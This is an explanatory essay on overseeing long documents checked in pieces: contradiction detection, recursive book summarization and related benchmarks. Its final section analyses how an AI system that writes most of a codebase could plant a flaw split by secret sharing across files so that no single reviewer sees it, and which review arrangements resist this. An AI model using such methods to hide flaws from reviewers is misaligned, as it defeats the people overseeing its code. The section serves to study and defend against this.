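Reviewers can instead label each statement in their chunks by subject and send the statements about each subject to a different person to compare. If the 1,000 statements concern 200 subjects with five statements each, only 2,000 pairs need to be compared. This saves comparisons and, for many contradictions, puts both of the conflicting statements in front of the same person. It doesn't get around the lower bound, because the reviewers still forward every statement.

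Sorting would catch a contradiction in the Sherlock Holmes novels, where Dr Watson's war wound is in a different part of his body in the second novel than in the first. Anyone who collected all the statements about the wound would notice. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) takes this example from the philosopher David Lewis.

Sorting fails when a clash depends on inference. Suppose a safety manual contains three statements: the pump room is locked at night, only the day supervisor has a key, and the night guard reads the gauge inside the room every hour. A sorter might file these under rooms, keys and guards, and nobody would see all three together. Sometimes a necessary premise isn't in the text. In the film *Citizen Kane*, another of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, Kane dies alone, yet reporters try to find out what his last word meant. These events contradict each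 other only if nobody hears the last words of a person who dies alone, a premise no reviewer could copy from the script.

It also fails when nobody thinks to extract the relevant fact. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 real inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Mismatches between a figure and the text, or within a figure, were among the most common. Reviewers who extracted only sentences would miss them.

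Li, Guo and colleagues built an automatic checker that works somewhat like this. It extracts passages about five broad topics, such as the timeline or the characters, and then compares the passages in pairs. To test it, they had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions. The checker found 55 percent of them, while two professional web novelists found 17 percent. Of the contradictions the checker reported, 88 percent were real.

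The novelists' result is a poor measure of what people can do. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which leaves less than five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day. The planted contradictions belonged to the five categories the checker was built to look for, so it might miss more of the contradictions outside those categories.

### Why alarms are easier to confirm than silence

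If a checker quotes "Item 4 was shipped" and "Item 4 was never shipped", anyone can look up both sentences and confirm the contradiction. The two quotes are a certificate, just as an account number that appears on two payment lists is a certificate that the lists overlap.

Proving that the shipping report is consistent can take n bits, because somebody may have to supply a status for every item.

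An overseer can therefore confirm a reported contradiction far more easily than the absence of one. Suppose 20 out of 100 reports contain one contradiction each, and a checker finds 55 percent of contradictions and raises no false alarms. It flags 11 reports, and the overseer can quickly confirm all of them. Of the 89 reports it doesn't flag, nine still contain a contradiction, so the chance that an unflagged report contains one has fallen only from 20 percent to about 10.

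Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and used an AI assistant, CLAIRE, to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts for 23 of them, which puts the rate at 3.3 percent, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. This is a lower bound, because CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the other 656 facts.

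The researchers also collected 955 facts and labelled each as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. Every "inconsistent" label comes with a passage that proves it. For each "consistent" label, annotators read 21 passages on average, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule out a conflict elsewhere. On the half of these facts set aside for testing, CLAIRE gave the right label 69 percent of the time without human help. One common mistake was confusing different people or things that share a name.

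Two quoted sentences aren't always enough to prove a contradiction. For example, "The warranty lasts two years" and "The warranty lasts five years" are consistent if a third sentence gives registered customers three extra years. Anyone checking a reported contradiction therefore has to consider whether something elsewhere in the document reconciles the two statements. This is usually manageable, because the document's author can point to the reconciling sentence if there is one.

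An alarm is worth much less if it doesn't identify the conflicting passages. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts and asked four smaller or older models whether a contract contained any discrepancy. When two parts of the contract directly contradicted each other, the models were right between 27 and 55 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least 90 percent of the contracts with such a flaw, but it also flagged many others. More than half of its alarms were false, so a lawyer would have learned almost nothing from a "yes" alone.

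In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded models on the sentences they returned as evidence. A model that returned the entire document would never miss a contradictory sentence, so the researchers also measured what share of the returned sentences belonged to the contradiction.

They then tried to improve the evidence with a method they call redact-and-retry. A model lists the sentences it considers contradictory, a program deletes them from the document, and the model tries again on what is left. These steps repeat until the model finds nothing more. It then rereads all the sentences it listed and keeps those that still seem contradictory.

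The researchers tested their method with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B on 891 documents, about half of which contained a contradiction. It gave better evidence overall than three other ways of prompting the models, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. The documents were short, with 37 sentences on average, and each faulty one had a single sentence marked as wrong. A model could get full marks without naming the sentence that the marked one contradicted, and a person would then still have to find it. The researchers also built a set with two sentences to find in each faulty document, and their method did well there too.

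### Planted errors in stories

Ahuja and colleagues tested how well models find continuity errors, their term for contradictions in fiction. They used language models to plant each error in four steps.

1. Divide a story into three acts.
2. Choose a fact from the first act that matters moderately to the plot.
3. Rewrite the story as if that fact were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

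One of the resulting stories opens on a late October afternoon, but its refugees later walk through morning mist under blooming branches.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o each story with the altered lines marked, and kept the story only if GPT-4o confirmed the error in at least four of five attempts. At least three people also judged each error, and they rejected about 30 percent. The final set had 414 short stories averaging 732 words, half with a planted error and half unaltered. A second set had 200 longer stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, 97 of them with an error.

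Models had to decide whether a story contained an error and, if so, identify both the faulty passage and the one it contradicted. The table shows how often four models judged correctly, and in what share of the faulty stories they also identified the right passages. These results are from early 2025, and each model has since had several successors.

| Model | Right verdict, short | Right verdict, longer | Error located, short | Error located, longer |
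|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 57% | 34% | 27% |
| o1 | 70% | 61% | 32% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 73% | 54% | 72% | 46% |

On the longer stories, a model that always answered "no error" would have been right 51 percent of the time, so most of these verdicts were close to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located the most errors, but it also raised many false alarms about stories that had no error. Nine English students, tested on 50 of the short stories, were right 76 percent of the time and mostly erred by overlooking details. The models more often misunderstood the text, for instance by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction.

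Ahuja and colleagues call the step with the marked lines a "much simpler problem" because the model has to check only those lines instead of every possible combination. GPT-4o had confirmed every error in the final set when the lines were marked, but without the marks it located only 34 percent of the errors in the short stories. In most of these stories, then, it could recognise the error but couldn't find it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had discarded the stories in which GPT-4o failed even with the marks. GPT-4o may also agree too readily that a marked line is wrong, since people rejected 30 percent of the errors it confirmed.

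Comparing every pair of sentences wasn't enough either. The researchers tried it with a small model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The model flagged every short story that contained an error and nearly every one that didn't, and it located only 2 percent of the errors. Sentences that seem contradictory in isolation often make sense in the story, as with the warranty.

Some of the errors that the models reported in the original stories turned out to be real, although the researchers had assumed those stories were consistent and counted such reports as false alarms. The researchers asked people to judge 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in the originals. The people accepted eight, and the researchers removed the stories containing them from the scoring. Nobody had proved that the original stories were consistent, which would have taken a lot of work.

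### Tests on scientific papers

Newer models have also had trouble with full papers. In *Not Search, But Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between searching a document for something specific and scanning it for problems that nobody has named. They had 15 models scan 715 scientific papers for errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average score of 30 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 23. The researchers deducted points for incomplete evidence, faulty reasoning and unrelated alarms, so these scores aren't the share of errors found. Many of the errors were flaws such as a badly designed experiment, rather than contradictions.

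They also tried eight systems that retrieve the passages most relevant to a question and pass them to a model, but none brought a significant improvement. Retrieval suits tasks like the repair manual, where an agent that knows the error code can look up the right entry, but someone checking for contradictions doesn't know in advance what to look up.

Models and people may also notice different contradictions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares several models with human experts on papers about microbes and cancer. The experts had noted 13 contradictions, all with little effect on the papers' reliability. The models found only one of these in the full papers, but GPT-5 found five that the human evaluator had missed. When two checkers' lists barely overlap, there are probably more contradictions that neither has found.

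A contradiction's importance seems to affect whether it gets noticed. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers, one in each copy. They used a language model to graph how each paper's main claims linked to the evidence and details behind them. AI systems reviewing the papers detected contradictions less often when more links separated them from a main claim. The number of links has little to do with the number of pages between two passages, since a claim in the abstract may link directly to a result in the appendix. A system might also notice a minor contradiction but leave it out of its review.

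Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than real ones. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) describe planting errors in papers without leaving telltale traces as one of the main challenges. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions found that 34 percent didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

### Distance, length or inference?

Some older models failed at inference even when there was hardly any text to search. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received short lists of relations between places that couldn't all be true, as when town A is north of B, B is north of C, and C is north of A. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15 percent of 380 cases. The reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, noticed it in 91 and 99 percent. Explicit inference over a few lines is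 therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

Most of the known contradictions in Wikipedia take little inference to spot. Of the 331 that Semnani and colleagues classified, 55 percent were conflicting numbers, and only 3 percent had to be inferred indirectly. But the researchers found these cases by searching for passages related to a given fact, which probably misses contradictions between passages that seem unrelated. The true share of indirect contradictions may therefore be higher.

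The evidence that longer documents are harder to check is mixed. Models did much worse on Ahuja and colleagues' longer stories, but those were all fairy tales, while the short ones also included legends and historical fiction. Among the short stories, length explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in any model's score. In the study of cancer papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found additional contradictions when they received isolated sections, which suggests that the rest of the paper had made those contradictions harder to find. But Yen and colleagues' recall tests showed that newer models can find a stated fact in a very long text when told what to look for.

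Longer documents are probably harder to check because they contain many more pairs of statements that could contradict each other. When a document doubles in length, the number of pairs roughly quadruples. Li, Guo and colleagues found that the number of contradictions in generated stories grew only about in proportion to length. If that holds more generally, each doubling means a checker has to sort through about twice as many pairs for each real contradiction. However, their checker might have missed more contradictions in longer stories, in which case the true number grew faster.

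Distance is the hardest of the three to assess. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart. But in Ahuja and colleagues' stories, the original fact was always in the first act and the error in a later one, so longer stories also put more text between them. To separate the effects of distance and length, a tester could place the same two contradictory sentences at different distances in a document of fixed length, then keep the distance fixed and vary the length.

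The best-supported explanation so far is that checkers miss contradictions because they don't find the statements they need to compare. GPT-4o recognised errors in marked lines that it couldn't find by itself. Semnani and colleagues observed that people, too, are generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggle to find the relevant pages. They had eight experienced Wikipedia editors look for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE's suggestions and in another with any other tools they liked. The editors found 65 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE.

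Lower bounds on communication can't explain these failures, because the models in the tests on stories and full papers were given the entire text and didn't depend on messages from anyone else. Dividing the text among reviewers would leave each with less to search, but it would add the index problem.

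## Summarizing a book from summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a system that summarizes whole novels, although its language model never reads more than about two pages of the original at once. They wanted to test scalable oversight on a task that people are slow to judge. The labelers they paid to write and rate summaries needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. A single step of the divided task took them less than a fiftieth of that time.

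### From passages to a book

The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books it trained on averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained, which took four levels for a typical book.

| Level | Tasks per book | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed |
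|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First merge | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | 192 tokens |
| Second merge | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |
| Final merge | 1 | the remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

Someone who starts reading in the middle of a book may not know who the characters are, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as would fit. About ten full-length summaries fit alongside a 600-token passage, covering roughly the previous 15 pages. The model therefore usually had summaries of recent events when it summarized a passage from the last chapter, but it had nothing from the first chapter, nor did it have anything from later chapters when it summarized the first.

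Labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and Wu and colleagues used these comparisons to train it further. The labelers judged each summary only against the model's direct input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and other summaries at the higher levels. They treated those input summaries as correct, so if the summary of a passage got an event wrong, they gave the next summary up a good rating for repeating the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the book, but their models could not take in enough text, and consulting the book would have complicated the task.

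### Results on 40 new books

The researchers tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, summarized it, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15 percent received a 5. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 is similar to the average rating of the human-written summaries. Most of the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

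The summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the system's summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. If each of four steps kept 90 percent of what matters, the final summary would keep about 66 percent. But the scores aren't strictly comparable, because the people who rated whole-book summaries had read the book and could notice omissions that nobody could have noticed at a single step. In the terms of Xu and colleagues' decomposition, the gap also includes the model's ordinary mistakes in reading and combining, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from splitting the book.

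Poor summaries at the lower levels made supervision harder at the higher ones. Labelers agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book and the step that merges them.

Wu and colleagues suspected that some failures came from dividing the book at all, and they describe three kinds. All three involve dependencies between pieces of the book, but they differ in structure and need different remedies.

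### A clue that matters only later

In a mystery, a stopped clock in the first chapter may identify the murderer in the last. Whoever summarizes the first chapter has to decide whether to mention the clock without knowing that it matters, which is the index problem again. The tree doesn't combine the clock and the solution until the final merge, when at most 384 tokens represent roughly the first third of the book.

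The capacity of such a summary is easy to calculate. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and 384 tokens carry at most about 6,000 bits. (Counting eight bits a character, as for the 500-word summaries discussed earlier, would give more than twice as much, but here the limit is on tokens.)

Suppose the first third of the book contains 10,000 yes-or-no details, such as whether the clock had stopped. The summary should allow the reader of the last chapter to answer a question about any one of them with a 1 percent risk of error. Without the summary, that reader is completely uncertain about each detail, which counts as one bit of uncertainty. With it, the uncertainty that can remain about an answer with error probability p is at most

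H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this is 0.081 bits, so the summary must have supplied at least 0.919 bits about each detail. If the details are independent, these amounts add up:

10,000 × (1 − 0.081) ≈ 9,200 bits

No 384-token summary can hold that much. With 6,000 bits, about 8 percent of the answers would be wrong even under the best possible code.

This bound assumes that each detail is equally likely to be a yes or a no, independently of the others, and that any of them might turn out to matter. It also assumes that the summarizer finishes before learning which detail matters, and that the reader of the last chapter has no information about the details except the summary. Real novels don't meet these conditions exactly. Someone who knows the genre can guess that a stopped clock is more likely to matter than the colour of the curtains, although mystery writers work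 hard to defeat such guesses.

The bound is also far above what summaries hold in practice, because they are prose rather than efficient codes. In a later study of book summaries, described below, an average summary of about 600 tokens contained 24 separate claims. At that rate, 384 tokens hold about 16 claims, so a summarizer will lose most clues long before it reaches the capacity of 6,000 bits.

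The bound no longer applies if the reader of the last chapter may go back to the first, because it limits only a message whose author doesn't yet know the question. As with the repair manual, asking first takes little communication, since naming one of 10,000 details takes 14 bits and the answer takes one. A twist that changes the meaning of many scenes doesn't need much communication either. If the last chapter reveals that the narrator is the murderer, someone can send that sentence back and have the earlier chapters summarized again with it in mind.

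In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used the summaries to answer questions about books and film scripts. When they gave the model the question at every step of the tree, the final summaries correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries written without the question. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and many of the questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied, so the low totals are weak evidence of the method's limits. The method's main disadvantage is that the model has to work through the whole tree again for every question.

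### A request for a hand

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage and a few earlier summaries as input, and it summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

Missing context caused this failure, and a short message such as "They are at a ball" would have prevented it. The person reading the previous pages doesn't need to guess which of 10,000 details will matter, because the setting of a scene affects almost everything in it. One remedy is therefore to give the model more of the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues tried supplying the preceding pages instead of summaries of them, but the results got worse because GPT-3 could take in too little text at once. Models that can take in a whole chapter don't have that problem.

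A labeler who sees only the passage may make the same mistake as the model, and a labeler further up the tree has no reason to doubt the proposal. More careful labelers wouldn't help much, since they still couldn't see the fact that settles the question.

### Resentment that builds up slowly

Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that grows through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Suppose a wife makes one slightly cold remark to her husband in each of a novel's 200 passages. Each passage's summary omits the remark because something else is more important, so the final summary describes a contented marriage.

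Sums are among the easiest things to compute in pieces, but the total of cold remarks comes out wrong here because every reader rounds a small amount down to zero before reporting it. The accountants could safely round each department's total to the nearest $100,000, but if they rounded each invoice that way, 1,000 invoices for $40,000 each would be reported as $0 instead of $40 million. Adding first and rounding afterwards fixes this. If each reader passes on a running count of cold remarks, the count never needs more than eight bits.

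However, somebody has to decide to count cold remarks. Twenty characters form 190 pairs, and each pair might come to love, envy, fear or resent each other, so counts for every possibility would fill much of the summary. A system could read the book twice, first to suggest themes and then to count the evidence for each. The theme in this example would be fairly easy to find, since a close reader could notice the coldness in any passage.

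None of these failures has the structure of the inner product. The marriage would be just as unhappy without one of its 200 cold remarks, whereas removing one flip from a photograph reverses its final orientation. The clock requires looking up a single detail, and the dance depends on a single fact about the scene. Even if a plot depended on whether two spies had exchanged a briefcase an odd or even number of times, it would need only one bit from each chapter, because that is plain parity.

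### Merging summaries or updating one

A model can also read a book in order and keep updating one summary, instead of merging summaries in a tree. It then has some information about the earlier chapters when it reaches a later one, which should help with dependencies between them. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using GPT-4 on 100 recently published books. Four people read the summaries and marked every place that confused them. They marked 840 places in the summaries written by updating and 353 in those written by merging, and the researchers sorted these 1,193 annotations into eight types. The table shows errors per 100 sentences.

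| Error | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| A person, object or place lacks explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| The story jumps abruptly | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Something is repeated | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| The summary contradicts itself | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The language is wrong or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

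Merging did better on every type of error except contradictions, where the two methods were about equal. Chang and colleagues think this is because updating requires harder decisions, such as what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. A novel, unlike the balls under cups, also has too many details for a running summary to hold, so each update is a new instance of the index problem.

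Summaries made by updating were much more coherent when the model had to update them less often. Coherence here is the share of sentences in which GPT-4 found no error. For Claude 2, that share was 79 percent when it read 2,048 tokens at a time and 91 percent when it read 88,000. An average book in the collection has 190,000 tokens, so the number of pieces fell from about 93 to three. With merging, the share was about 90 percent at both sizes.

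The annotators didn't always prefer the more coherent summaries. When they compared GPT-4's summaries directly, they found the updated version more detailed 83 percent of the time and preferred it overall 44 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the merged version.

These figures measure only whether a summary makes sense, because the annotators never saw the books. They might have marked nothing in a summary that turned Austen's dance into a marriage proposal and stayed consistent with that change.

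### Comparing summaries with the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether summaries are true by hiring 14 people who had already read newly published novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 books by merging. The books were too recent for the models to have learned much about them in training. GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each claim and commented on what the summaries left out.

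| Model | Tokens per piece | Claims true to the book | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

Since the models differ in many ways, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Still, GPT-4 Turbo read pieces almost 50 times as long as GPT-4's and was no more accurate, and readers criticized its omissions more often. Claude 3 Opus could read most of the books in one piece, yet half of its summaries lacked something important. At least a fifth of them gave too much attention to the ending and too little to the beginning. Wu and colleagues' model instead favoured earlier material.

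Readers had to infer that about half of the false claims were wrong, because no statement in the book directly refuted them. Some true claims were just as hard to support. One reader said that for claims about a book's style or intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". A theme like the slow growth of resentment has no short certificate of the kind that proves a contradiction, because each quotation supplies only a small part of the evidence.

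Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. Readers had marked 69 claims about seven books as false and 654 as true. The researchers scored models by F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. A checker that flagged every claim would score 17 out of 100. Claude 3 Opus, the best model tested, scored 58 when given the entire book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the entire book and only 26 with the quotations that the readers had chosen as evidence. A short quotation may be sufficient evidence only for someone who already knows the book.

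Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built a harder test of the same skill, called NoCha. Readers of 67 books, nearly all of them recent, wrote 1,001 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. A model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and got credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. GPT-4o did best, with 56 percent. It judged about 77 percent of single claims correctly, while other people who had read the books agreed with the intended answer on 148 of 152.

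In one of the novels, either of two men could be the father of a woman's child. Much later, one of them tells the child's daughter that he is her grandfather. Gemini Pro 1.5 rejected the true claim that he was the father, because the book never states this explicitly. To verify the claim, a reader has to follow a chain of family relations across the book, much like pointer chasing.

The researchers had readers label 121 of the pairs by how much of the book was needed to judge them. The six strongest models together got 60 percent right when one or two sentences were enough, 48 percent when a longer passage was needed, and 42 percent when the evidence was spread over the whole book. Pairs of this last kind were the most common, at 48 percent of those labelled.

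Search helped mainly with the easiest pairs. Karpinska and colleagues had a search program select 50 excerpts related to each claim, about 17 percent of a book on average, and gave only those to GPT-4o. It judged 73 percent of the pairs that depended on one or two sentences correctly, but only 41 percent of those that depended on the whole book. Only about 15 of the labelled pairs were easy ones, so the 73 percent figure is uncertain, but the pattern fits the theory. Search solves the index problem once somebody has asked a question, but it helps much less when the evidence is spread thinly.

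### When the whole book fits

Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree of summaries. The first chapter is still available when the model reads the last, so the index bound no longer applies within the model, although the model may not use the first chapter.

Part of the NoCha experiment separates the effect of length from that of distance, which the studies of contradictions didn't do. The researchers took claims about single stories in four collections and gave the models either just the story, about 21,000 tokens, or the whole collection, about 129,000. The evidence was the same and equally far apart in both cases, so only the amount of irrelevant text changed. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by up to 44.5 percentage points with the full collection. GPT-4o and some others lost less, and the Gemini models were fairly robust. Extra text alone can therefore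 greatly reduce accuracy for some models.

Models improved quickly in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes as 36 questions about 30 stories, tests whether models understand characters' beliefs, the order of events and what the text only implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 answered every question correctly at 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent. The Decoder also describes a later comparison in which o3's accuracy fell sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90 percent. o3's limit of 200,000 tokens may partly explain the drop, because it left the model little room to reason. With only 36 questions, a single mistake lowers the score by almost three points.

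Today's models would probably do even better on such questions. Yen and colleagues' tests suggest that the remaining difficulty is state tracking rather than recall. Finding the stopped clock when asked about it requires recall, while noticing that 200 cold remarks add up to an unhappy marriage is closer to state tracking. Nobody seems to have tested newer models on this specific task.

A question also specifies what to look for, which a request for a summary doesn't. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, either from the full text or from what the models remembered from training. Each model wrote five summaries per book under each condition. The two models then judged all 25 pairings of a full-text summary with one from memory, so a book's score could range from −25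 (the full text always won) to 25 (memory always won).

For most books, summaries written from the full text beat summaries written from memory, often by more than 20 points. But for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory won by 19 to 25 points, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, summaries from memory won by more than 20 points with some combinations of summarizing model and judge. Some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* stopped before the end, although it had room to continue. A model given the whole book can evidently write a worse summary than it would from memory. This comparison works only for famous books, because a model can't summarize a new book from memory.

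### A judge who hasn't read the book

The models in that study judged which summary was more complete without seeing the book, so they couldn't tell whether an event that appeared in only one summary was real or invented. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries of the four most unusual books and mostly agreed with the models, but some summaries of the other 21 books may have scored well partly because they included invented events.

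Extra detail does carry that risk. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that summary sentences unrelated to any of a book's key facts were especially likely to be unfaithful, most of all in narratives. Its faithfulness scores, from 0.15 to 0.67, are much lower than those of Kim and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measures, so the difference doesn't mean summaries got worse.

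People who oversee book summaries are usually in the same position as these judges. Readers in Kim and colleagues' study took about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book they already knew, at $40 per summary. Somebody who had to read the book first would need about twice as long. An overseer could instead ask the model to justify each claim, but in the NoCha study the share of correct answers with a faulty explanation ranged from 17 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 66 percent for Gemini Flash 1.5.

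Another shortcut is to test a summary with questions that a model has written from an outline of the book, but those questions won't cover details missing from the outline. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes small models that became much better at judging claims written from such outlines. They improved less on the claims that human readers wrote for NoCha, probably because those can depend on small details that an outline leaves out.

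An overseer can check for omissions by reading a random sample of the book and asking whether the summary accounts for it. Wu and colleagues' labelers needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, so reading ten of the 200 passages would take about 25 minutes. If the summary leaves out a storyline that runs through a fifth of the passages, the sample will include part of that storyline about 89 percent of the time. If the summary leaves out a clue that appears in only one passage, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it, and even then the overseer might not recognise it as a clue.

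## Whether an AI system could spread a flaw on purpose

Suppose a company has a quick check that catches 99 percent of the accidental flaws in its software. The other 1 percent are of an unusual kind that the check can't detect. Someone who knows how the check works and plants flaws on purpose will choose that kind every time, so the check will catch none of them.

Worst-case bounds matter more when the author may be hostile. Yao proved that every function has some distribution of inputs on which a protocol that may sometimes fail needs as much communication as a randomized one that must handle every input. Ordinary artifacts may never resemble that distribution, but a saboteur can deliberately draw from it. For disjointness, this could mean writing two long random lists and putting one item on both.

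Some checks work even when an AI system spreads a flaw on purpose. Random fingerprints, for example, work as well against a hostile author as against accidental errors, as long as the author can't predict the random choices. A hostile author can exploit protocols that rely on typical inputs, but not those that work on every input.

A flaw that is provably hard to check for in pieces is also hard to disguise. In the permissions system, the reviewers need long messages only if there are tens of thousands of independent settings. They would question a module that opened 10,000 operations to all staff in no recognisable pattern, even before comparing it with another module. An AI system could much more easily hide one important detail among many ordinary ones, so that no reviewer knows it is worth reporting. This is the index problem, and cryptography can make it worse by splitting the detail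 into parts that mean nothing separately.

### Splitting a secret into meaningless parts

You can divide a one-bit secret into three shares by tossing two coins and writing down the results as the first two shares, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third share is whichever bit makes the total number of ones odd when the secret is 1 and even when it is 0.

| Secret | Possible shares |
|---|---|
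| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Someone whose first two shares are 1 and 0 knows that the full set is either 101, which means the secret is 0, or 100, which means it is 1, and both are equally likely. The same is true for any other pair of shares, so no amount of computing power can extract any information about the secret from two shares.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a more flexible scheme, which divides a number into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a randomly sloped line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is the height of another point on the line. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the secret, but one piece is consistent with every possible secret.

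Shamir keeps only the remainders after division by a prime number, so that all the possibilities are exactly equally likely. With the prime 11, a secret of 5 and a slope of 3, the first three pieces are 8, 0 and 3. Someone who has only the 8 can't rule out any secret from 0 to 10, because each is consistent with some slope. For larger k, Shamir replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1.

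An author can therefore spread information across pieces so that no group of fewer than k pieces reveals anything about it. But the guarantee applies only to people who hold fewer than k. In the one-bit scheme, the secret is the parity of the pieces, which looks random to anyone missing a piece but can be computed if each reviewer sends one bit. Secret sharing therefore doesn't make a check require much communication in Yao's model. It endangers oversight because each piece looks like a coin toss, so no reviewer has a reason to mention theirs.

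### One author for most of the code

When different people write a program's modules, anyone who wants to spread a flaw across several of them usually needs accomplices or unusually broad access. Shamir relied on a similar obstacle in an example where a company's cheques need three executives' electronic cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

AI systems weaken this obstacle because one model may write most of a codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and most companies probably rely on AI less. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as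 Claude writes it.

Claude also reviews proposed code changes at Anthropic before they enter the codebase. The company found in retrospect that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That figure doesn't measure how many planted flaws the reviews would catch. If the same model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims.

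An author who writes every module still has to keep any one reviewer from seeing all the parts of the flaw. With secret sharing, the author doesn't need to know who will read which file, only that nobody will read all the files that matter. That is easy to predict when reviewers always work through one file or one change at a time. It is much harder when reviewers divide the work at random after the author has finished, or when one reviewer can search the whole project. Greater capability doesn't help an author predict a random choice that nobody has made yet, but this limit exists only if reviewers do divide the work at random.

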